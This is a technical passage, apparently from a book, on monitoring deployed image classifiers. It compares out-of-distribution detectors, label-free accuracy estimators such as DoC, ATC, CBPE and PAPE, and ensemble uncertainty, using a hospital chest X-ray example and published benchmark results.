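A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard four correct predictions for each wrong one. There is also no obvious step at which the photographs stop belonging to the original distribution. A later chapter describes a similar case in pathology, where the site whose data differed more did not reduce performance.

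The other mismatch occurs when the classifier gets a familiar input wrong. To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every image from an unfamiliar dataset and no others. They tested it with two network architectures and 27 unfamiliar datasets, covering new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks (images changed to fool the network). It typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, and more when they were altered or adversarial.

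The 7% would be much higher in most hospitals, because these benchmarks contain far more unfamiliar inputs than a hospital would normally see. If 50 of a week's 1,000 X-rays show a condition the classifier has no class for, it will get all 50 wrong. If it also gets 95 of the other 950 wrong, a perfect OOD detector would catch 50 of the 145 errors (34%) and miss the other 95 (66%).

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection, so a developer who chooses from an OOD leaderboard may not get the monitor that is best at catching errors. An easy improvement was to fit the monitor only on training images that the classifier gets right. For a simple monitor that draws boxes around the features of each class, this raised the share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, with hardly any loss of precision.

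### Why better scores may not be enough

A classifier learns features that distinguish its own classes from each other, but those features may not distinguish these classes from other inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores based on such a classifier therefore have errors that a better scoring formula cannot remove.

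Scores based on features do worst when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

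One way to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable in larger networks is to train a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. In one test, the familiar images came from ImageNet and the unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar photographs in other classes. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95. A linear classifier may miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so the unavoidable error could be smaller.

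Even when the features contain the difference, irrelevant differences can obscure it in a distance score. Li, Lu and colleagues selected the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given unfamiliar dataset, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds of unfamiliar input will appear. The relative distance, which removes some irrelevant variation, gave little or no improvement with vision transformers.

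Scores computed from a network's class outputs mix uncertainty about which class an input belongs to with uncertainty about whether it belongs to any of them. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks had low confidence on these photographs, and the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. The confidence score's FPR95 averaged 66.5% over 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets. Larger networks did better, with an FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD of 77% for ResNet-50 and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2.

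How serious these failures are depends on what the score is for. Confidently classifying a dog as a truck is bad for any purpose. But flagging a familiar photograph because its class is unclear could help an error alarm, since classifiers often get ambiguous inputs wrong. In one of the language tests, a model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI, passed as familiar. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have labelled many of these pairs correctly, and an error alarm would not need to flag those.

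Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most new classes. However, it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar images, so a developer who uses it to make a classifier safer could end up with more errors to detect.

### Grading both jobs at once

More recent work tests how well OOD scores help reject errors as well as unfamiliar inputs. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that many popular OOD methods are worse than plain confidence at detecting errors on familiar data. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones was 0.85 with confidence and 0.77 with energy.

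They explain this by comparing the best possible rules for catching errors and for catching unfamiliar inputs. The first rejects an input when its most likely class isn't likely enough. The second rejects an input when it is rare in the reference data compared with how common it is elsewhere. So the two rules can reject different films. A film halfway between pneumonia and no pneumonia may be common in the reference data but easy to get wrong, while one with unusually extensive pneumonia may be rare but easy to get right. Training can make a score even more like the second rule. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proved that when developers train energy on both reference and unfamiliar examples, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that tells the two datasets apart.

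In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) proposed accepting a prediction only if two scores, one for the input's familiarity and one for the model's confidence, each pass their own threshold. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every level of strictness, and counted each accepted unfamiliar input as an error. The results below are for an ImageNet classifier, with "near" datasets that resemble ImageNet and "far" ones that do not. Lower values are better.

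| Rule | Near | Far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence alone | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance alone | 0.261 | 0.103 |
| Energy alone | 0.356 | 0.214 |
| Confidence and Mahalanobis distance | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Confidence and nearest-neighbour distance | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| Confidence and energy | 0.241 | 0.098 |

None of these OOD scores alone beats confidence. Adding a feature distance to confidence cuts the far figure by about a fifth and the near figure by about 6%. Adding energy barely helps, presumably because it is computed from the same class scores as confidence.

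Two thresholds can't do worse than one on this measure, because the measure uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data. In practice, developers have to choose thresholds beforehand. Li, Sha and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-100 classifier, using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, and then tested it on handwritten digits. Their F1 score, which is high when a system accepts many correct predictions and few wrong ones, was 0.244 with confidence alone and 0.260 with both scores. The best thresholds for the digits would have given 0.319, so choosing thresholds on CIFAR-10 instead of the digits lowered F1 by more than adding the second score raised it.

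### A test on medical images

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on medical vision-language models, which classify an image by how well it matches a written description of each class. The main test used FLAIR, a model for photographs of the retina. The familiar images showed healthy eyes or diabetic retinopathy. The unfamiliar ones showed other eye diseases, the familiar conditions photographed with an ultra-wide-field camera, or everyday objects from ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

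| Score | Other eye diseases | Ultra-wide-field camera | Everyday objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.539 | 0.424 | 0.764 |
| Energy | 0.398 | 0.438 | 0.714 |
| Confidence with detailed descriptions | 0.667 | 0.877 | 0.824 |
| PROTON | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.845 |

With the usual short class names, confidence and energy are useful only for everyday objects. At the 95% threshold, confidence would flag 5.4% of the ultra-wide-field images and 5% of the familiar ones, so a hospital could switch entirely to ultra-wide-field cameras and see almost no extra flags.

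The features do distinguish the two cameras. Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, computed from labelled reference images, reached 0.708 and 0.686 on the ultra-wide-field images. Das and colleagues propose PROTON for hospitals without such data. For each class, it keeps the features of up to 100 recent images that the model classified with a confidence of at least 0.7 and averages them into a prototype. It then measures the distance from a new image to the nearest prototype and combines that distance with confidence. When the image type changed in chest X-rays, PROTON raised AUROC from 0.447 to 0.904. *CLASP* (2026) also combines image features with text matching, on the grounds that the best match alone discards useful information.

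PROTON learns what is familiar from the images it is monitoring, which is a drawback for an alarm. When only 10% of the incoming retinal images were familiar, its AUROC for the ultra-wide-field camera fell to 0.509. If a hospital permanently replaced its camera, confident predictions on the new images would gradually fill the store, and PROTON would start to treat those images as familiar. PROTON seems better suited to picking out odd images among mostly familiar ones than to detecting a lasting change.

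As in other benchmarks, the AUROCs in this test measure how well the scores tell sets of images apart. FLAIR may diagnose many of the ultra-wide-field images correctly, in which case an alarm about the new camera would be false.

### Refusing inputs outside the intended use

An OOD score can still be useful for refusing inputs that a classifier was never meant to handle. If someone sends a knee X-ray to the chest classifier, neither "pneumonia" nor "no pneumonia" is a sensible answer, and we don't need to estimate the error rate to know that the system should refuse it. Guérin and colleagues note that a classifier cannot be right about an input from a new class, so rejecting it never discards a correct prediction. A hospital may also want to refuse some inputs that the classifier would get right, such as children's X-rays if the regulator approved the classifier only for adults.

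Theory offers some support for this use when the unwanted inputs are different enough. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. If a gap of known size separates the two groups, a detector can succeed by accepting only inputs within that distance of a familiar example (a nearest-neighbour rule). It isn't enough that the groups never overlap, because unfamiliar inputs could still lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. Even with a gap, the number of examples the detector needs has a fixed limit only if the familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size.

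The hospital can use different thresholds for refusing films and raising the alarm. With a threshold that lets 95% of reference films pass, the system would refuse about 50 ordinary films a week. If five misdirected films also arrive, at least nine in ten refusals will be mistakes. Knee X-rays probably score far above this threshold, so the hospital could raise it to let 99.5% of reference films pass and refuse only about five ordinary films a week.

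If developers know which inputs to exclude, they can train the classifier with an extra class for them. Li, Lu and colleagues tested this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. For a classifier of adult chest X-rays, knee X-rays are easy to collect as examples for the extra class. Children's chest X-rays may look too much like adults' for either method, and the hospital would do better to check the patient's age in the record.

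## Estimating accuracy from confidence

The tolerance ε is a rise in error, so a hospital can't compare it directly with a count of unfamiliar films. An accuracy estimator gives a number in the same units by using the model's outputs on an unlabelled monitoring window to estimate the share of correct predictions. Each estimator works only as long as some quantity taken from the reference data stays the same in deployment. Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator works under every shift.

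### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean confidence of the n cases in the window:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i s_i

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues proved that this estimate is unbiased if the model is calibrated on the deployment data. Calibration means that P(correct | s) = s, so averaging over all the confidence values that occur in deployment gives

accuracy = E[P(correct | s)] = E[s]

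The mean confidence of a random sample of cases also has the expected value E[s], so on average it equals the accuracy.

When a model is not calibrated, using its mean confidence to estimate its accuracy gives an error equal to the difference between the two. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, showed that this error is never larger than the calibration error on the deployment data. It can be smaller when overconfidence on some predictions offsets underconfidence on others.

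For the later week of the running example, average confidence gives an estimate of 0.88, while the true accuracy is 0.80. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues also derived confidence intervals for the estimate. If the model is calibrated and each prediction is independently correct with probability s_i, the week's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i)) / n. With 1,000 X-rays and a mean confidence of 0.88, that is at most 0.010, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.90. The true accuracy is far outside this interval because the interval accounts for chance but not for miscalibration. A larger window would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

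### Difference of confidences

The hospital already knows that its classifier was overconfident by 0.04 on the reference data. Difference of confidences (DoC) uses this knowledge. It starts from the reference accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (mean reference confidence − mean window confidence)

For the later week, this gives 0.90 − (0.94 − 0.88) = 0.84. The estimate would be exact if the classifier were still overconfident by 0.04. Its overconfidence has grown to 0.08, so the estimate is 0.04 too high.

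This form of DoC subtracts one point of estimated accuracy for each point of lost confidence, but confidence fell much less than accuracy in the tests by Su and colleagues. For their ConvNeXt-T on the new subtypes of ImageNet-25, DoC would have estimated an accuracy of 82.6%, when the true accuracy was 61.3%.

The original version of DoC, which Guillory and colleagues published in 2021, estimates the ratio from data. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues describe the method as adding different kinds of synthetic noise to labelled data, then fitting a regression that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence. In the running example, the right ratio would be 1.67 points of accuracy per point of confidence. But a ratio that fits noisy images may not fit other shifts, as Su and colleagues showed when they compared corrupted images with new subtypes.

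### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error on the reference data, here 0.10.
2. Find the threshold t such that 10% of the reference cases have a confidence below t.
3. Take the share of the window's cases with a confidence below t as the estimated error.

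If 170 of the later week's 1,000 X-rays fall below the threshold t, the estimated error is 0.17 and the estimated accuracy is 0.83. The estimate is exact whenever the number of correct predictions below t equals the number of wrong predictions above it, so the X-rays below t don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. The choice of t makes these two numbers equal on the reference data, and ATC relies on them staying equal on later data.

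In tests on image and language benchmarks, Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They tried both confidence and predictive entropy as the score.

The table compares the three estimators on the running example and on the earlier classifier that relied partly on a printed scanner marker.

| | Running example | Marker agrees with the lungs on 80% of films, down from 90% | No markers printed |
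| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| DoC | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATC | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the running example, average confidence doesn't set off the alarm. DoC and ATC estimate the error at 0.16 and 0.17, above the limit of 0.15, so both set it off even though they overestimate accuracy. If the hospital had set ε to 0.08 instead of 0.05, neither would have set off the alarm, although the true rise in error of 0.10 would still have been harmful.

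ATC gives the best estimate of the marker classifier's accuracy when the marker becomes less reliable, because the threshold still separates wrong predictions from right ones. It gives the worst estimate when the hospital stops printing markers. Every film then scores below the threshold, so ATC estimates that every prediction is wrong, although all of them are right.

A software update that rescales the model's scores can also mislead DoC and ATC. The hospital can easily fix this by running the reference films through the updated model and recomputing their mean confidence and the threshold.

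### What accuracy leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy can hide a serious failure if one class is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia.

| | Reference data | After a shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia, found | 40 | 10 |
| Pneumonia, missed | 10 | 40 |
| No pneumonia, wrongly flagged | 40 | 10 |
| No pneumonia, correctly cleared | 910 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
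| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first four rows are the confusion matrix, which counts true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). Recall, the share of patients with the condition that the classifier finds, has fallen sharply. Accuracy is unchanged because the classifier makes 30 more false negatives but 30 fewer false positives. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, is TP / (TP + FP), which is 0.50 in both columns.

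In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) report a real model that predicted diabetes with an accuracy of 87.7% but a recall of only 12.3%. In the dataset, 12.7% of people had diabetes, so a model that always answered "no diabetes" would have had an accuracy of 87.3%.

### Estimating the whole confusion matrix

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates all four counts for a two-class model. The first step is to fit a calibration map on the reference data, which converts the model's score for a film into a probability p that the patient has pneumonia. If the classifier predicts pneumonia for a film with p = 0.8, that film adds 0.8 to the expected number of true positives and 0.2 to the expected number of false positives. Summing over the window gives

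TP = Σ p_i and FP = Σ (1 − p_i), over films with a prediction of "pneumonia"

FN = Σ p_i and TN = Σ (1 − p_i), over films with a prediction of "no pneumonia"

Suppose that in the later week the classifier predicts pneumonia for 200 films, with a mean calibrated p of 0.80, and no pneumonia for the other 800, with a mean p of 0.15. The estimated counts are 160 true positives, 40 false positives, 120 false negatives and 680 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 0.84, which is the average confidence after recalibration. The estimated precision is 0.80 and the estimated recall is 160/280 = 0.57. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is estimated as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 0.67.

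Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues proved that these estimates are unbiased and become more precise as the window grows, provided the probabilities are calibrated on the deployment data. They also showed how to compute a probability distribution for each metric, which gives an interval. In simulations with calibrated scores, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) was tested with XGBoost, a common method for tabular data, on eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, using 1,000 random windows of 500 cases for each dataset. Without a shift, the average error in estimated accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points. With a shift, it was below 4 points on six datasets, 6.2 points on a hypertension dataset and 31.6 points on ASSISTments, a dataset from an online tutoring platform. ASSISTments had the largest drop in accuracy,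 from 94.2% to 58.6%. CBPE still estimated about 90%, so an alarm based on it would have missed most of the drop.

The errors in the accuracy estimates closely followed the calibration errors, with a correlation of 0.96, but for recall the correlation was only 0.20. On ASSISTments, the recall estimate was almost perfect because the model predicted the positive class for nearly every case and so missed few positives. Errors in precision and recall can also cancel out in F1. On the hypertension data, the estimates were off by 11.4 points for precision and 6.4 for recall but by only 0.1 for F1, so an operator who monitored only F1 would have thought that CBPE was working well.

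### Recalibrating for the shifted inputs

CBPE calibrates on the reference data, where the mix of cases may differ from the current one. Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), the method that Białek and colleagues propose, first gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the deployment data:

1. Train a second classifier to tell reference inputs from window inputs. Its output h(x) is the probability that input x comes from the window.
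2. Give each reference case the weight w(x) = (n_ref / n_window) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)), which estimates how much more common such inputs have become.
3. Fit the calibration map on the weighted reference cases and their labels.
4. Apply the map to the model's scores in the window and estimate the metrics as in CBPE.

Suppose the X-ray classifier is right on 95% of films from the fixed scanner and 70% of films from the portable one, but gives every film a confidence of 0.94. The portable scanner's share of films rises from 20% in the reference data to 60% in the window.

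CBPE learns from the reference data that a confidence of 0.94 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.90, and it still estimates 0.90 because confidence hasn't changed. PAPE weights portable films by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and fixed-scanner films by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Over 1,000 reference films, the weighted accuracy is (200 × 3 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.5 × 0.95) / 1,000 = 0.80, the true accuracy in the window. PAPE can therefore detect a harmful covariate shift even when mean confidence stays the same, as long as the change is visible in the inputs.

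Like any reweighting for covariate shift, PAPE fails under concept shift and needs reference cases of every kind that appears in the window. If the hospital had never used a portable scanner before, the reference set would contain no portable films to give more weight to.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data. They combined five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model, then removed small datasets and models that did worse than chance, which left 959 dataset-model pairs. They trained the models on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the reference and estimated performance on 36,557 chunks of 2,000 cases each from 2017 and 2018. The table gives the mean error in units of the standard deviation that chance alone produces in a chunk of that size.

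| Estimator | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.68 | 2.54 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 3.02 |
| DoC, with regression | 1.18 | 2.58 |
| CBPE | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Importance weighting | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| PAPE | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Importance weighting uses the same weights as PAPE but applies them directly to the model's correct and incorrect predictions on the reference data. Even an estimate equal to the model's underlying accuracy would have an error of about 0.8 on this scale, so PAPE's result is close to the best possible.

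The gain in accuracy estimation is small in absolute terms. For a model with an accuracy of 80%, one unit is about 0.9 percentage points, so PAPE is only about 0.6 points better on average than assuming that nothing has changed. PAPE's advantage was larger in chunks where performance had changed more, but most census chunks changed little, so the test provides less evidence about sudden failures. The 2024 paper presented PAPE as suitable for any type of data, but in the NeurIPS version, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) describe it as a method for two-class models on tabular data. Weighting images is harder because a classifier can often tell two sets of images apart by details unrelated to the diagnosis, which makes the weights extreme.

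NannyML, a Belgian company that makes model-monitoring software, has a commercial interest in both CBPE and PAPE. Two of the CBPE paper's four authors and three of the 2024 PAPE paper's four authors worked there.

### A test on chest X-rays

An evaluation from outside the company gave less favourable results for CBPE. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) used three public collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 100,000 images. They trained separate classifiers on each collection for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They then estimated each classifier's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

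The mean error in estimated accuracy was 0.007 within a collection and 0.05 on the other collections, which is as large as the tolerance in the running example. A hospital with that tolerance could easily miss a harmful shift or get a false alarm.

CBPE's estimates of recall were much worse than its estimates of accuracy, and its estimates of precision and F1 failed badly. However, Flühmann and colleagues applied CBPE to the classifiers' raw probabilities, skipping the calibration step because temperature scaling hadn't clearly helped in preliminary tests. ATC and DoC were still corrected using the reference labels, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to CBPE.

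They also extended ATC and DoC to estimate the confusion matrix. Their version of ATC uses separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions. It sets the positive threshold so that the share of positive predictions above it in the reference data equals their precision, and sets the negative threshold the same way. This version gave the best results overall on the other collections.

Two further experiments, both on pleural effusion, used artificial shifts. In one, Flühmann and colleagues added white vertical bars to the sides of images so that, in 80% of the training and reference images, bars were present when there was effusion and absent when there wasn't. The classifier learned to rely on the bars. The researchers then varied the share of test images that followed this pattern from 0% to 100%. As the share fell below 80%, the estimates dropped, but by less than actual performance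 did. An alarm based on these estimates would still respond to such a shift, but later than it should.

The other experiment varied the share of patients with effusion, which was 38% in the original data, from 5% to 95%. All the estimators became unreliable as prevalence moved away from 38%, though plain ATC and DoC still gave good estimates of recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients the classifier clears), which don't depend on prevalence. But they missed much of the change in precision and F1. The confusion-matrix methods tracked precision and F1 better, though with large errors, and wrongly showed changes in recall and specificity.

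By Bayes' rule, a film with a calibrated risk of 70% when prevalence is 38% has a risk of only 17% when prevalence is 5%, but CBPE would still count it as 0.7 of a true positive. The same drop in prevalence would reduce the precision of a classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 from 0.83 to 0.30. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals also run methods that detect a shift and identify its type.

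### A separate correction for each class

A single correction for all predictions can hide opposite errors in different classes. Suppose that on the reference data the X-ray classifier predicts "no pneumonia" for 900 films, with a mean confidence of 0.95, and "pneumonia" for 100, with a mean confidence of 0.85. If both kinds of prediction are right 90% of the time, the classifier is overconfident by 0.05 when it predicts "no pneumonia" and underconfident by 0.05 when it predicts "pneumonia". Over all films, it is overconfident by 0.04.

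If the model later predicts pneumonia for 400 of 1,000 films, and its confidence and accuracy within each predicted class stay the same, its mean confidence falls to 0.91. DoC then estimates an accuracy of 0.87. A version with a separate correction for each predicted class gives the correct accuracy, 0.90.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, a tool that fits separate temperatures, DoC corrections or ATC thresholds for each predicted class. It can also replace confidence with other scores, such as entropy or energy, and average the probabilities from three calibrated methods. They tested it in 6,572 settings, covering three classification tasks and three segmentation tasks (outlining a structure in a scan).

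The table shows their mean errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the classification tasks with confidence as the score. One task used CIFAR-10 photographs with 95 synthetic corruptions. The other used a skin lesion classifier trained on one collection and tested on seven from other institutions.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10, one correction | CIFAR-10, one per class | Skin lesions, one correction | Skin lesions, one per class |
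| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 32.6 | – | 20.8 | – |
| Average confidence after temperature scaling | 6.5 | 7.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| DoC | 11.7 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 5.0 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

Separate corrections help ATC most, barely help DoC and don't help average confidence after temperature scaling. MOVAL's combined estimate was off by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.9 on skin lesions. Across all three classification tasks, its error was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method.

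ATC does much better than DoC here but did worse on the census data, probably because the models differ in calibration. Deep image networks are often badly overconfident, so their confidence values are a poor guide to accuracy, and a threshold can help because it uses only the order of those values. Models of tabular data tend to be better calibrated, so reducing each probability to "above" or "below" the threshold discards useful information. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues also found, on synthetic data with covariate shift, that average confidence often beat more complex estimators but that the ranking of estimators depended heavily on the case.

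Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues also reduced the errors in estimating other metrics, but many remained large. In classification, the mean error fell from 20.6 to 14.8 points for F1 and from 27.3 to 24.1 for precision, which leaves the precision estimate of little use for an alarm. Errors were smaller in segmentation, where the F1 error fell from 7.1 to 3.4 points for two-dimensional heart scans and from 16.1 to 7.7 for three-dimensional scans of the prostate and brain.

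Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues used different combinations of methods for different tasks and metrics. Without labels from the shifted data, an operator with a new task can't check which combination works best. MOVAL is also meant mainly for changes of scanner or imaging protocol. When a CIFAR-10 test set contained only the two rarest classes, separate corrections reduced the mean error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too large to be useful. They advise checking a small labelled sample when a shift may be more severe, and they treat strong disagreement between the scores as a sign of such a shift.

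### Confidence and the spread of predictions

Average confidence can be high even when a classifier is clearly faulty, for example when it confidently gives every photograph the same label. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model's predictions are spread over the classes.

Their best measure was the nuclear norm. One puts the predicted probabilities in a matrix P, with a row for each of n cases and a column for each of k classes, adds up the matrix's singular values and rescales the sum:

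N = (Σ_j σ_j(P)) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The singular values σ_j measure how much the rows vary in independent directions. With ten classes and many cases, N is 1 when every prediction is fully confident and the classes are predicted equally often. It is 0.32 when every prediction is the same class with full confidence, and 0.10 when every prediction gives all ten classes equal probability. Average confidence is 1 in both of the first two situations and 0.10 in the third, so it doesn't distinguish the first two.

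Deng, Tu and colleagues tested how closely a straight line fits the relationship between each measure and a model's accuracy across many shifted datasets. The R² of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line, averaged 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for ATC, 0.87 for DoC and 0.86 for average confidence. The differences were larger for some models. For ConvNeXt on corrupted ImageNet photographs, R² was 0.97 with the nuclear norm, 0.54 with average confidence and 0.41 with ATC.

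Even with a high R², an operator who wants to estimate accuracy has to fit the line on labelled datasets with various shifts and assume that the new shift follows it. For the nuclear norm, real datasets such as sketches and unusual views of objects did lie close to a line fitted on synthetic corruptions.

The nuclear norm is less suitable when classes are very unequal, as in most screening. It became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC remained reliable. Suppose the X-ray classifier is always right and fully confident. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, N is 0.85. If an outbreak raises this to 20%, N rises to 0.95, although accuracy hasn't changed. When the outbreak ends, N falls back to 0.85, which could set off an alarm for a falling nuclear norm even though the classifier is still always right.

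## Using ensembles and Bayesian approximations as a signal

The accuracy estimators in the last chapter start from one network's probabilities and can inherit its overconfidence. Another approach is to compare predictions for the same film from several networks that fit the training data about equally well. Fitting that data makes the networks give similar answers on familiar films but leaves them freer to differ on unfamiliar ones. If they differ most where the classifier tends to be wrong, their disagreement is a useful signal.

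### Where the extra predictions come from

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks of the same design. Each learns from the whole dataset but starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Giving each member its own random resample of the data made results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

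Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and developers normally disable it afterwards. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on, running each input through the network many times with different units off, and averaging the outputs. The paper showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over possible sets of weights in proportion to their probability given the data.

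A Bayesian last layer treats only the weights of the network's final layer as uncertain. The network computes a film's features once, and the method then samples many sets of last-layer weights and averages the resulting probabilities. The samples can come from a Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on the trained weights and makes it wider in directions where the training loss changes little. They can also come from variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight during training.

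*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists the resources the methods need, where m is the amount for the whole network, d is the amount for its last layer and k is the number of predictions to average.

| Method | Computation per film | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | m | m |
| Deep ensemble | k × m | k × m |
| Monte Carlo dropout | k × m | m |
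| Bayesian last layer (variational) | m + (k − 1) × d | m + d |

If the last layer accounts for a thousandth of a network's computation, an ensemble or dropout uses 5 times the computation of a single forward pass to make five predictions, while a Bayesian last layer uses 1.004 times.

Even this option, which needs little compute, can fix a problem from an earlier chapter, where a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough. As an input moves away from the data, one class's lead over the other grows, but so does the spread of that lead across the sampled weights. If the lead's mean and standard deviation are equal and grow together, about 84% of the samples end up favouring that class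 with near certainty and 16% favour the other, so the average confidence levels off at about 0.84.

The proof doesn't help when an unfamiliar film has the same features as a familiar one, because every sampled last layer then gives both films the same output. D3M, a monitor described in the next chapter, samples from a Bayesian last layer.

### Splitting predictive entropy in two

Averaging the members' probabilities hides whether each member was unsure or the members contradicted each other. Entropy can separate these cases. Let p_mk be the probability that member m gives class k, and let p̄_k be the average over all M members. The predictive entropy of the ensemble is

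H(p̄) = −Σ_k p̄_k ln p̄_k = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln p̄_k

Replacing ln p̄_k with ln p_mk − ln(p_mk / p̄_k) gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk ln(p_mk / p̄_k)

The first term is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member, which measures how much knowing the member would reduce uncertainty about the class. This information is never negative and is zero only when all members give the same probabilities.

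The table works this out for five members and two classes. It uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

| Probability of pneumonia from each member | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five give 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Three give 0.99, two give 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Five give 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

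The first two films have nearly the same predictive entropy for different reasons. The first might be too blurred for anyone to read, and this kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric. The second might be of a kind that the training data don't contain enough information to classify. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data could reduce it.

If the third patient doesn't have pneumonia, all five members are wrong, and neither predictive entropy nor mutual information shows the error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, likewise warns that members that have learned highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

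### Calibration as the shift grows

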